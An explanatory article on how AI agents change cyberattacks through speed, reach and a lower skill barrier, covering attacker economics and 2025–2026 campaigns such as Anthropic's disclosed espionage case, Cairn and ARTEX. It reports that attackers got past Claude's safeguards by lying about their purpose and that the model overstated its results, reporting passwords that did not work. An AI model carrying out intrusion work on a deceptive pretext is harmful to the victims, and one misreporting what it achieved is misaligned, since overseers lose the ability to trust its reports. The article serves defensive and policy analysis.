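# AI-Enabled Attacks: Speed, Reach and the Falling Skill Barrier

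## What do speed, reach and skill mean in an attack?

An AI-enabled attack is an attempt to harm people or organisations in which the attacker uses an AI model for some or all of the work. The term covers fraud, abusive images, the misuse of biology, and computer intrusion, which means entering a computer system without permission to steal, spy or cause damage. AI can make an attack faster, let one attacker target more victims, and let people who previously lacked the skill carry out attacks. Any of these changes can happen without the others, although writers often treat them as one.

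### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually takes several steps. The attacker first looks for a target by learning which organisations run software with a known flaw, who works there and what is worth taking. The attacker then gets in, either through a flaw in the software or by tricking an employee out of a password. The first account an attacker controls usually gives little power, since an ordinary employee cannot read everyone's files, so the attacker tries to gain privileges, meaning the rights of an administrator. Next, the attacker moves through the network from machine to machine (lateral movement) until something valuable is within reach. The attacker can then copy the data, destroy it, or use ransomware to lock it and demand a ransom.

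Authors divide this sequence differently. A leaflet for organisations, *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, has four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses the defence company Lockheed Martin's seven-stage chain, which has separate steps for preparing the malicious software and for communicating with it once it is in place. The number of stages matters less than the fact that each needs different knowledge and that an attack can fail at any of them.

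This is why Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind look for bottlenecks, the stages that take an attacker the most time, effort or expertise. If writing a deceptive email takes an hour and finding a way from one machine to the next takes a week, a tool that writes the email in a second saves only an hour, while one that halves the week's work saves days. A model's score on a single hacking exercise is therefore weak evidence about attacks until someone has worked out which stage the exercise represents and whether that stage was holding attackers back.

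### Three changes in one invented case

Suppose Dana, an experienced criminal, steals patient records from dental clinics. She spends eight working days studying a clinic and finding a way in, then two days inside its network. She works on one clinic at a time, so she attacks two in a month of twenty working days. Her cousin Leo wants to do the same but has no idea how.

If a tool cuts Dana's time inside the network from two days to one hour and changes nothing else, her attacks are faster but her reach is the same. She takes the saved days off and still attacks two clinics a month. But a clinic whose technician checks the system every evening used to have two chances to catch her, and now it may have none.

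If she instead had a tool that let her work on ten clinics at once, each at her original pace, she would attack twenty a month. Each clinic would still have as long to notice her as before, so this tool increases her reach without changing her speed.

If Dana instead has no tool and Leo has one that guides him through a single attack, he needs twenty days, four of them inside the network. Nobody has become faster, and nobody attacks more clinics than Dana already did, but the clinics now face two attackers instead of one. The skill barrier, meaning the knowledge and practice a person needs to cause a given harm, has dropped.

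In real attacks, these changes reinforce each other. If Dana had kept working during the days she saved, some of her speed would have become reach. This may be why people who study attacks group the changes differently. Rodriguez and colleagues combine speed and scale as "throughput uplift" and call the spread of skills to more people "capability uplift". Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence work, lists "scale, speed and sophistication", as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*. Sophistication differs from the skill barrier. An expert who uses AI to build a cleverer attack extends what the most capable attackers can do, whereas Leo's tool reduced the skill needed to attack at all.

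Each change also needs its own measurement. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring speed by timing a task with and without AI, reach by testing whether a system can repeat the task across many targets, and skill by estimating how much expertise the user still needs. In their test, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 security challenges, and they concluded that the AI of the time mainly added speed and scale. That model is now several generations old, so the result is useful mostly as an example of the changes arriving separately.

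### Chatbots, agents and frameworks

How much an attacker gains depends on how much of the work the software takes over. A chatbot gives advice, but the person still has to decide whether to believe it, type the commands and work out what to do when they fail. The advice can lower the skill barrier by supplying knowledge the person lacks. It does much less to extend their reach, because they still have to carry out every step themselves. Beginners need the most help when something has gone wrong, but a chatbot is least helpful then because they don't know enough to describe the problem.

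An agent is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps to pursue a goal. It runs in a loop in which the model outputs an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the model as input for the next action. A person can set the goal and leave. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines agents similarly and adds that they work with little or no human oversight.

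An attack framework connects models to hacking tools and coordinates agents across several stages of an intrusion. One agent might look for targets while another tests for flaws and a third sorts stolen files. Some frameworks use many agents, as in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). Frameworks can extend an attacker's reach because whoever runs one can start more agents without hiring more people. They can also reduce the skill an attacker needs, since building a good framework takes expertise but the person running it need not have built it. Criminals were using tools written by others long before AI, and this practice makes it hard to infer an attacker's skill from the quality of an attack.

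Few attackers need to train their own models. In an assessment covering the period to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it almost certain that most threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. If 40 of 100 beginners complete an exercise with AI and 30 of 100 comparable beginners complete it without, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Without the second group, nobody could tell how many of the 40 would have succeeded anyway. For example, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of their 157 participants AI tools and the other half none.

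Even keeping AI from the comparison group is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, notes that these groups commonly have basic internet access and that search engines now include AI. Participants can also use a commercial chatbot at home. Both kinds of access would tend to make measured uplift too small.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how leading organisations use the word "uplift" and finds that their definitions contradict one another. The research institute RAND has counted any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute applies the term to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another, with no human in the comparison. Two uplift figures may therefore measure different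 things.

Some published uplift ratings are forecasts rather than trial results. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which the NCSC published in January 2024, graded the uplift its analysts expected by 2025 for each stage of an intrusion and each class of attacker. For less-skilled criminals, they expected significant uplift in phishing (tricking people with deceptive messages) and none in lateral movement. For well-resourced states, they expected only moderate uplift in finding targets. The analysts had access to classified intelligence, but their forecasts are now old. Grading each stage and class of attacker separately is still useful, because how much AI helps depends on both.

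Marginal risk is the harm a tool adds beyond what people could already do by other means. It can be small even when uplift, which describes a person's performance, is large. Leo's uplift is large, since he went from no clinics to one. But if he could always have paid Dana a modest sum to attack that clinic for him, his new ability adds little harm. Conversely, an expert who already succeeds at every exercise shows no uplift in success rate, but may do far more damage with a tool that repeats the work a hundred times.

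*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing marginal risk, the risk a new tool adds to what already exists. The paper covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, but the method also works for other tools. An analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and defences that exist without the new tool. The analyst can then look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that those six had not shown any added risk on their own, though the studies were not necessarily wrong.

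The obvious comparison for an AI model is a search engine. A model that explains something already on Wikipedia may give the user only convenience. An AI system that finds flaws has to be compared with a person using existing tools, which is a tougher test. Long before language models, programmers had "fuzzers", which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it breaks, and free software for testing a network's defences.

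When analysts assess what AI adds to an attacker's abilities, the comparison they most easily forget is with hiring a criminal. The NCSC described a market in which groups sell cybercrime "as a service", so people with money but no skill could already buy an attack. AI adds something for those who could not find a seller, could not pay, or feared that the seller would cheat them or turn out to be a police officer. The number of such people is hard to measure. The NCSC also expected capable groups to sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. If so, hired criminals use AI too, and the baseline already includes part of the effect that analysts want to measure.

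The choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to add much risk. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk relative to "existing models or other technologies". Almost any new release adds little risk compared with last month's model, but many small additions can amount to a large one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the harm that would occur without AI and then counting the additional harm that AI enables. That method suits the question of how much difference AI has made overall. For a company deciding whether to release a model, comparing it with what is already available is more useful, provided somebody also tracks the cumulative increase in risk.

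Kapoor and colleagues examined one case from computer security, the automated search for software flaws, and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with such models, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. That judgment was reasonable in early 2024. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that by November 2026 Google was describing attackers who combined leading commercial models with locally hosted ones to find and exploit flaws. The method is still sound, but the risk in that case needs to be reassessed.

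### The 2018 report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was the first comprehensive treatment of the claim that AI would give attackers speed, reach and skill. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, companies and civil society groups, and it grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. It covered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years.

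Brundage and colleagues start from two properties of AI systems. A system is "efficient" if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could. It is "scalable" if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. They expected the wide spread of efficient systems to let more people carry out attacks. If the systems were also scalable, existing attackers could attack at a higher rate. Cheaper attacks would also make more targets worth attacking. By "rate" they meant how often someone can attack, which is closer to Dana's reach than to the length of a single break-in.

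They also expected AI to ease a trade-off between scale and effectiveness. Their main example was spear phishing, in which the attacker researches a victim and writes a message tailored to them. This works better than sending everyone the same email, but the labour limits how many people an attacker can target. Automating the research and writing would remove much of that limit.

All this was a forecast by researchers who knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack. They cited a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents expected one within a year. Bengio and colleagues have since found strong evidence that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in attacks. In February 2026 they wrote that no fully autonomous attack had been reported. In July the security firm Sysdig said it had documented one, a ransomware operation covered by The News International's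 *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026). In November Google described a different campaign that it believed was the first. The two claims to be first conflict, but either case makes the February statement out of date.

The expectations about the number of attacks and attackers are harder to test. Investigators can count and time attacks, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection. To show that AI has produced more attackers, investigators would have to know who the attackers were and what they could have done without it. Brundage and colleagues also made their forecast conditional on defences failing to keep up, so a year with few attacks could mean either that the forecast was wrong or that defences had kept up.

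They also expected attacks to become harder to trace, but the early evidence is mixed. According to Otto, the automated tools that Google studied gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. Comments in the code pointed to Russian speakers, but Google did not name a group or a state.

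## Why does automation make attacks cheaper to repeat?

The noisy tools that Google studied would suit a burglar with only one target badly. They suit an attacker who can afford to fail often, and that depends on a short calculation. On average, an attempt pays when

chance of success × value of the haul > cost of the attempt.

The break-even haul is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. It is the least that one success must bring in to cover the failures too. Suppose that Dana, an invented criminal who steals records from dental clinics, values her time at $200 a day and spends ten days on each clinic. Each attempt then costs her $2,000. If half her attempts fail, each success has to pay for two attempts, so the records must sell for more than $4,000 for her to make a profit. A clinic whose records would sell for $3,000 is not worth her time.

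The haul is what Dana ends up with, which may be far less than the clinic loses. Her cost includes whatever price she puts on the risk of prison.

### Scalable and targeted attacks

In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet. Many neglected even basic security, yet only a small fraction seemed to fall victim to an attack each year. The classic model of security can't explain this on its own. It assumes that a defender has to block every possible attack because the attacker will find any remaining weak point, so most careless users should have lost their savings long ago. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Cormac Herley (2010) looked for the explanation in what attackers spend and earn.

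Herley distinguishes scalable attacks from targeted ones. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches. A fraudster who has written one deceptive email can send it to a million addresses for little more than it costs to send it to a thousand. A targeted attack requires work on each victim, so its cost rises with every victim added. Scalable attacks therefore reach orders of magnitude more people. A targeted attacker can compensate only by choosing victims who are worth more than average, which works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can identify them.

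*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that criminals who prey on internet users need either costs that grow more slowly than the number of targets or an efficient way to find the few victims worth the effort. Many attacks are technically possible but would lose money. On this view, ordinary people and small firms are protected in large part because they aren't worth an attacker's time.

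Part of an intrusion has always been easy to scale. A criminal can scan the whole internet for one known flaw and try the same attack on every machine that has it. An intrusion takes more work when that attack fails or the machine turns out to be unusual, because someone then has to study that particular system. According to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an analysis from the policy institute IAPS, human operators spend hours or days on the steps of an intrusion.

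An AI agent can read an error message, try something else and carry on through the night, so the attacker pays for computing instead of spending hours of their own time. The attack still isn't strictly scalable in Herley's sense, because twice as many targets mean roughly twice the model bill, whereas a fraudster can double a mailing list almost for free. But if the cost per target falls from hundreds of dollars to a few, the attacker can go after many targets, much as a spammer does, while still adapting to each one. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues expected the same of tailored phishing emails, and agents extend the idea from writing a message to carrying out the break-in.

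### The campaign of September 2026

A campaign that began on 25 September 2026 provides unusually detailed numbers. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found that criminals had left the control panels of an attack framework open to anyone on the internet, so he could watch them work. The framework, Cairn, is open source, and its author says it was not meant for hacking. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) first reported the campaign on 19 October, after Reuters reporters had examined the records themselves and identified victims, including the farm equipment maker Deere.

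The most prolific operator wrote in Chinese and used AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had breached sites belonging to more than 100 companies. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), Claims Journal's reprint of the full report, includes Fagerland's estimate that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

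That works out at roughly $4 per attempt and, with about one attempt in twelve succeeding, $50 per breach. If a person did the same work by hand with the same success rate, spending ten hours on each site at $50 an hour, each attempt would cost $500. The attacker would then need to make about $6,000 from each breach to break even, instead of about $50.

A lower cost per attempt also reduces how much an attacker needs to know. In a hypothetical example, an attacker faces 1,000 shops that look alike from outside. A successful attack yields $50,000 at ten of them, $5,000 at ninety and $200 at the other 900. The average haul is $1,130, so with a one-in-twelve chance of success, an attempt on a random shop brings in about $94 on average. An attacker who spends $500 of labour on each attempt loses about $406 a time and can profit only by finding out which shops are rich. An attacker who spends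 $4 makes about $90 a time without knowing anything about the shops, and even the $200 shops are worth attacking. Rich shops probably defend themselves better than this example assumes, but if the ten richest were impossible to enter and the attacker skipped them, the rest would still bring in about $53 per attempt.

Better defences have less effect on an automated attacker's choice of victims. Halving the success rate would double the haul each attacker needs to break even. For the person working by hand, it would rise from $6,000 to $12,000, which might rule out many targets. For the agents, it would rise from $50 to $100, which would rule out very few, so the attacker using them would have little reason to stop even though fewer attacks would succeed.

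The operator gained mainly reach, since the individual break-ins were not especially fast. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives an average of just under 23 hours for the successful ones. A hundred of those would take about 2,300 hours one after another, but the campaign had been running for only about 500 hours when Reuters took its count, so the agents must have worked on several sites at once. One person working forty-hour weeks at the same pace would have needed more than a year for the successes alone.

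The agents also varied their methods. In one case, they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and reported getting into one after hours of trial and error. Claims Journal quotes Fagerland, who has almost three decades in the field, as saying that such solutions are "not straightforward". This kind of persistence used to require a person's attention, but here the agents applied it to one of more than a thousand targets.

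### What the $5,000 leaves out

The $5,000 is a rough estimate because NorForge could not see how many tokens the agents had used. Radar Digital reports that NorForge's researchers put the cost at about $5 per project, including failed and interrupted ones, and the success rate at about 10%, which again gives $50 per breach. This matches Reuters' figures but does not independently confirm them, since both sets of numbers come from NorForge. The success rate is also uncertain because, although the researchers confirmed some of the break-ins directly, different groups of operators used different criteria for when a project was complete.

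Only a very large error would change the comparison, though. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, a breach would cost $500, a twelfth of the $6,000 in the example of manual work. The bigger problem is that model use was only one of the operator's expenses.

Someone had to prepare the list of targets. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre Fagerland, 2026) includes a typical task that describes the targets as confirmed shopping sites with substantial traffic, where an automated check had shown that a customer could place an order. The instructions to the agents were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, but the system that produced and fed in the tasks must have taken time to build. The operator also had to rent servers for at least 14 control panels, but paid nothing for Cairn itself, because its author had developed it and given it away.

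Reuters describes a single hacker, while Fagerland more cautiously describes a cluster of activity, with over 1,100 attack projects on panels that probably belong to the same group. If five people ran it, labour could easily cost more than the model, but $10,000 of labour spread over 1,200 sites would add only about $8 to each attempt. Such costs matter less as the list of sites grows, because most of them pay for things the operator builds once.

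Attackers can also pay less than an attack appears to cost. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes an attack on the coding platform OpenCode in which the intruders spent their victims' money. The same article quotes Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, who thinks that agents' low cost "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation". The campaign supports his view on the cost of gaining access, but that does not establish whether it made money.

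### Turning access into money

A breach does not always give the attacker something to sell. Reuters could not establish how much data the operator took. Deere found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The home appliance company SharkNinja said the intruders had reached a standalone site that held only product support information, which may be worth nothing to a thief. Cummins, an engine manufacturer, was investigating a site that an outside supplier ran for it. If each breach took $50 of model use and only one in twenty led to something saleable, that one would have to bring in $1,000 to cover the model use for all twenty.

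Fagerland concluded that the operator wanted lasting access to shops and their payment systems to make money from it later. Making that money involves several kinds of work, and not all of them get cheaper the way breaking in has.

Choosing targets is already partly automatic, as the list of working shops shows. Software can check whether a site takes orders and how many visitors it has. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a company keeps its card details on the targeted system, or how much it would pay to keep its customer records private. When attempts are cheap, attackers have less need to know this in advance, but somebody still has to sort through a hundred break-ins afterwards to find the few that matter, and agents could do some of that sorting too.

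More computing power does little to speed up ransom negotiations. A model can write the messages, but the victim has to decide whether to trust a criminal's promise, often with lawyers and an insurer involved. Sales of stolen data are limited by the number of buyers. If automation doubles the supply of stolen card numbers and the number of buyers stays the same, the price will tend to fall, and the cards lose their value once the banks cancel them. Laundering the proceeds requires accounts and usually people willing to move money through them. These people take a share, may steal the rest, and can lead the police to the attacker.

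Independent attackers also compete for the same victims, which lowers the return for each, as Herley points out in the summary of a talk on the economics of cybercrime. If three criminals copy the same customer list from the same shop, the third copy won't sell for much. Cheap agents make this overlap more likely, because more attackers can afford to try the same shops.

Suppose that turning one breach into money takes a day of work worth $300. An attacker using agents then needs to take $350 per breach to break even, with $50 covering the break-in and $300 covering the cashing out. An attacker who breaks in by hand needs $6,300. Automation greatly reduces the total, but most of what remains is for work the agents didn't do. Even if models became free, the break-even amount would fall only from $350 to $300. Cashing out also limits volume, because one person would need a hundred working days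 to process a hundred breaches from a three-week campaign.

How firm that limit is depends on how much of the cashing out agents can learn to do, which will differ between crimes. A thief who steals cryptocurrency needs no buyer, and one of the other operators Fagerland watched tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Spies and people who only want to cause damage don't need to sell anything. For financial crime, the limits suggest another way to defend. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* recommends considering how attackers choose targets and make money, as well as their technical limits. A bank that cancels stolen cards within an hour lowers the value of every haul, whichever flaw the thief used.

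### Estimating the number of attacks

Lower costs should lead to more attempts, but the break-even condition doesn't show how many more. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the increase in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the organisation SaferAI. The report models nine scenarios, each defined by the type of attack, attacker and victim. One covers ransomware and another the disruption of infrastructure. The report grades attackers' abilities on a scale from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable institutions.

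For each scenario, Murray and colleagues calculate the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They first estimate these factors for a world with little or no AI, using threat reports and past cases. They then estimate how each would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of security tasks for testing AI. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised the attempts per attacker by half, the chance of success by a fifth and the damage per success by a tenth, total damage would be almost four times as high (2 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 3.96).

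They define "volume uplift" as an increase in the number of attacks that attackers can launch. They distinguish it from "efficacy uplift", a higher chance of success, and "target uplift", the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better defended victims. In the invented figures above, the number of attacks triples, and the rest of the increase comes from a higher success rate and greater damage.

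In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI. Murray and colleagues found no single factor behind the increases, and no consistent difference in how much AI helped weak and strong attackers. Estimated risk was significantly higher still for an AI that could reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. That estimate is probably a better guide to the models of late 2026 than the 2025 figures are.

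In a model like this, the number of attempts need not rise. An attacker whose agents can get into a large bank may give up on corner shops and make fewer, longer attempts at larger hauls, which would do more damage overall. The September campaign instead targeted many ordinary sites. Both responses make sense under the break-even condition, because attackers can profit from smaller hauls when labour is cheaper and can go after larger ones when their agents are more capable.

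The estimates rest heavily on judgement. For one of the nine scenarios, nine security experts took part in a Delphi study, in which they gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had language models play the experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A computer simulation then drew repeatedly from the ranges in these estimates to produce a spread of possible totals. That spread reflects the experts' uncertainty, but the simulation can't correct a mistake they share.

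The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as how many attackers there would be and how often each would try, and much less about the chances of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while the number of attacks has no upper limit. The simulated experts matched the human ones well on probabilities but often predicted much smaller increases in the quantities, and they were more certain of their answers. Estimates of attack volume are therefore among the least reliable parts of the model, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

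Data from observed campaigns could replace some of this guesswork. An operator who attempts 1,200 sites in three weeks is on course for about 20,000 a year, which is more than an expert might have been willing to estimate in 2025. That figure is a poor guide to the average, though, because it comes from the busiest operator Fagerland found, and he could find these operators only because they had left their panels open.

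## What have attackers done with AI agents so far?

Much of the public record of agents in real attacks comes from mistakes like those open control panels. Most of the rest comes from AI companies, which can see how customers use their models, and security companies, which see what happens on the networks they protect.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first long account of such an attack, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to the report, Anthropic's staff noticed in mid-September 2025 that a group was using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic attributed the operation to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical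 manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

The attackers built their own framework, which split each intrusion into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. After a person gave the framework a target, the agents mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, they tested stolen passwords, moved between machines and sorted the data by its intelligence value. People approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by lying about who they were and what the work was for.

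Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the volume and timing of the requests, which peaked at several per second, far faster than anyone can type. The percentage is imprecise because Anthropic doesn't define a unit of work. In one of its examples, the agents worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. In another, the agents worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes. In both, the person's share of the time was about 3–5%, but it included the decision to attack, which mattered more than any single command.

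The agents also made errors that slowed the attackers down. Claude often overstated what it had achieved, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check every result themselves or build something that could. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What the critics doubted

Many security specialists were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. The main objections appear in the comments under Schneier's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025), a blog post that quoted Anthropic's announcement. Some people called the report marketing. An AI company does gain if the public believes its product can do the work of a team of hackers, and Anthropic argued in the same report that defenders needed Claude for protection.

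A more specific complaint was that Anthropic had not published the technical traces of the attack, which security companies usually release so that others can search their own networks for them. Without these traces, outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account. One commenter summarised a critical post by a blogger called djnn as a request for them. The same commenter cited the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who thought most organisations simply needed better basic defences.

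A year later, few people could still doubt that such an attack was possible. Security companies with no stake in Claude had recovered attackers' logs and found agents from several developers doing similar work. Some of those companies, and eventually the FBI, also published the kind of traces that critics had asked for. None of this confirms Anthropic's figures for September 2025, which come from its reading of its own records. Hutchins's point looks stronger now, since most of the flaws that agents exploited in 2026 were old and ordinary.

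### Sharing the work in mid-2026

By the summer of 2026, attackers were dividing the work between people and agents in different ways. On 30 July, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on a Chinese-speaking attacker who directed an agent through a messaging app. The agent had accidentally started a file server that exposed its working directory to the internet. IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* quotes Andy Piazza, a Unit 42 director, saying his team could read the attacker's instructions to the model and watch various attacks being tried.

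OODA Loop's *Chinese-Speaking Threat Actor Harnesses AI Models for Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that the agent searched for targets and flaws without help, but the confirmed results came from the attacker breaking in by hand. Those records do not quite fit the word "autonomous" in the headline.

Other attackers broke in by conventional means and then handed over to an agent. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns tracked by Unit 42 in which agents used standard hacking tools to carry out intrusions. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than ten of these campaigns between July and September, with victims ranging from governments to hotels and farms. In every case the attackers first got in through a vulnerable web application. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes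 of activity, or roughly one every ten seconds. Another campaign lasted 12 days and passed 8,000 commands.

The security company Kaspersky found a similar handover in attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Zeljka Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, writes that the intruders broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then brought in the agent, using the CyberStrikeAI framework. The agent took three to four days to gain control of the accounts that administer the whole network. In the last stretch, it moved between machines, collected passwords and exported a database in under an hour.

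### ARTEX, from release to bank thefts

The group that Anthropic caught had to build its own framework, but within a year attackers could download one, such as ARTEX. ARTEX is a penetration testing tool, meaning software that finds a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, ARTEX uses an outside AI model to turn it into commands, and several agents carry them out.

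Sources differ on when ARTEX appeared. The FBI says July 2026 in an alert reproduced in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), while Greig (2026) says August in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. The FBI dates the first malicious use to August at the latest, so either way criminals were using it within weeks. The developer, who had said ARTEX was for authorised testing, removed the code on 8 October, but copies kept circulating.

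The first widely reported victims were South Korean financial institutions. *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published by the security company CrowdStrike on 7 October, does not name a culprit. The FBI describes the motive as financial and says personal information on about 67,000 people was stolen. As in the July case, carelessness allowed investigators to see how the attacker worked. Bot Mutiny's summary of the case, *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), notes that the attacker, who wrote in Chinese, had left directories open that contained the histories of sessions with Claude agents.

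In October, Microsoft linked ARTEX to a supply-chain attack, in which intruders use one supplier to reach many of its customers. The supplier was ConnectWise, whose software IT firms use to manage other companies' computers. Microsoft attributed the attack to a Chinese state-backed group that it calls Storm-0940. The attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments, according to the FBI, but evidently succeeded in far fewer. Arghire (2026), in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, writes that the attackers targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to "some environments".

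In one of the two cases, the FBI counts people whose data was stolen, and in the other it counts places where someone tried a password. Neither number shows how the agents and their operators divided the work or how many attempts failed.

One ARTEX victim, the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), published its own account of the attack. DIVD, which reports security flaws to the organisations affected, said that an AI agent acting autonomously had attacked its network in September. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites the news site BleepingComputer, DIVD said the agent used two previously undisclosed flaws and took 12 minutes to get from first access to full control of a system. The agent also sent more than 450,000 requests and wrote 2,500 scripts.

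The DIVD case suggests that agents do more than speed up old techniques. Unlike most accounts of such attacks, this one comes from a victim with no security product to sell. A person would have had little time to direct the intrusion in twelve minutes, although someone could have chosen DIVD as the target beforehand.

Amazon's security staff found attackers using ARTEX in a more inventive way, according to Greig. The attackers stole credentials for AI services and used them to run the agents that looked for more credentials, so earlier victims paid for the models used to attack later ones. Another group used ARTEX in a campaign to defeat cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks with live deepfakes (AI-generated video or audio of a person).

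### More than 200 organisations in 11 days

The largest ARTEX campaign with a published count began on 17 October 2026. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October, attributes it to a China-linked espionage group. The company had followed the group since 2021 and had never before seen it use AI tools. Over 11 days, one ARTEX controller ran operations against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 US organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear energy.

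CrowdStrike has given different figures for how many of the attacks succeeded. *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations. CrowdStrike also saw attempts to guess or find passwords at 12 or more others. But *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports CrowdStrike as saying that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or, with "moderate confidence", showed evidence of a successful intrusion. The article's headline presents this as 140 compromised targets.

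Nine out of 200 is a success rate below 5%, about half that of the campaign against 1,200 online shops. 140 out of 200 would be 70%, which is extraordinarily high against some of the world's better-defended networks. The figures could both be true if CrowdStrike had strong evidence for nine intrusions and weaker signs of about 130 more. Until someone publishes the evidence for the others, nine is the safer figure to use, as a minimum.

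CrowdStrike learned an unusual amount about the people involved because the controller sometimes exposed its own files, and the company recovered transcripts from it. The transcripts contain orders in Chinese, labelled as human instructions, that told the agents what to do at particular points. The agents pursued several routes at once and tried another when one failed. At a Greek government body, the operator gave them keys from a stolen 2022 copy of its mail directory. Apparently nobody had changed the keys since, and the agents used them to read staff email. The intrusion might have failed without the stolen file.

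Such targets may also cost more to attack than online shops did, though either amount is trivial for a government. The agents that planned one intrusion took in about 1.4 billion tokens. At an assumed price of ten cents per million, planning alone would cost $140, compared with roughly $4 for a whole attempt on a shop.

### Cairn against smaller groups of targets

Cairn, the framework used against the online shops, also appeared in a campaign that looked like espionage. On 12 November, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described attackers running a modified version of it in August and September. They carried out 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained unauthorised access or retrieved data at ten of them.

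In the attacks described in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Mirko Zorz, 2026), an operator often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal. The model then took one action after another until it judged the goal met, it ran out of options, or the operator stopped it. Some operations ended after 20 minutes, and others ran for more than 50 hours.

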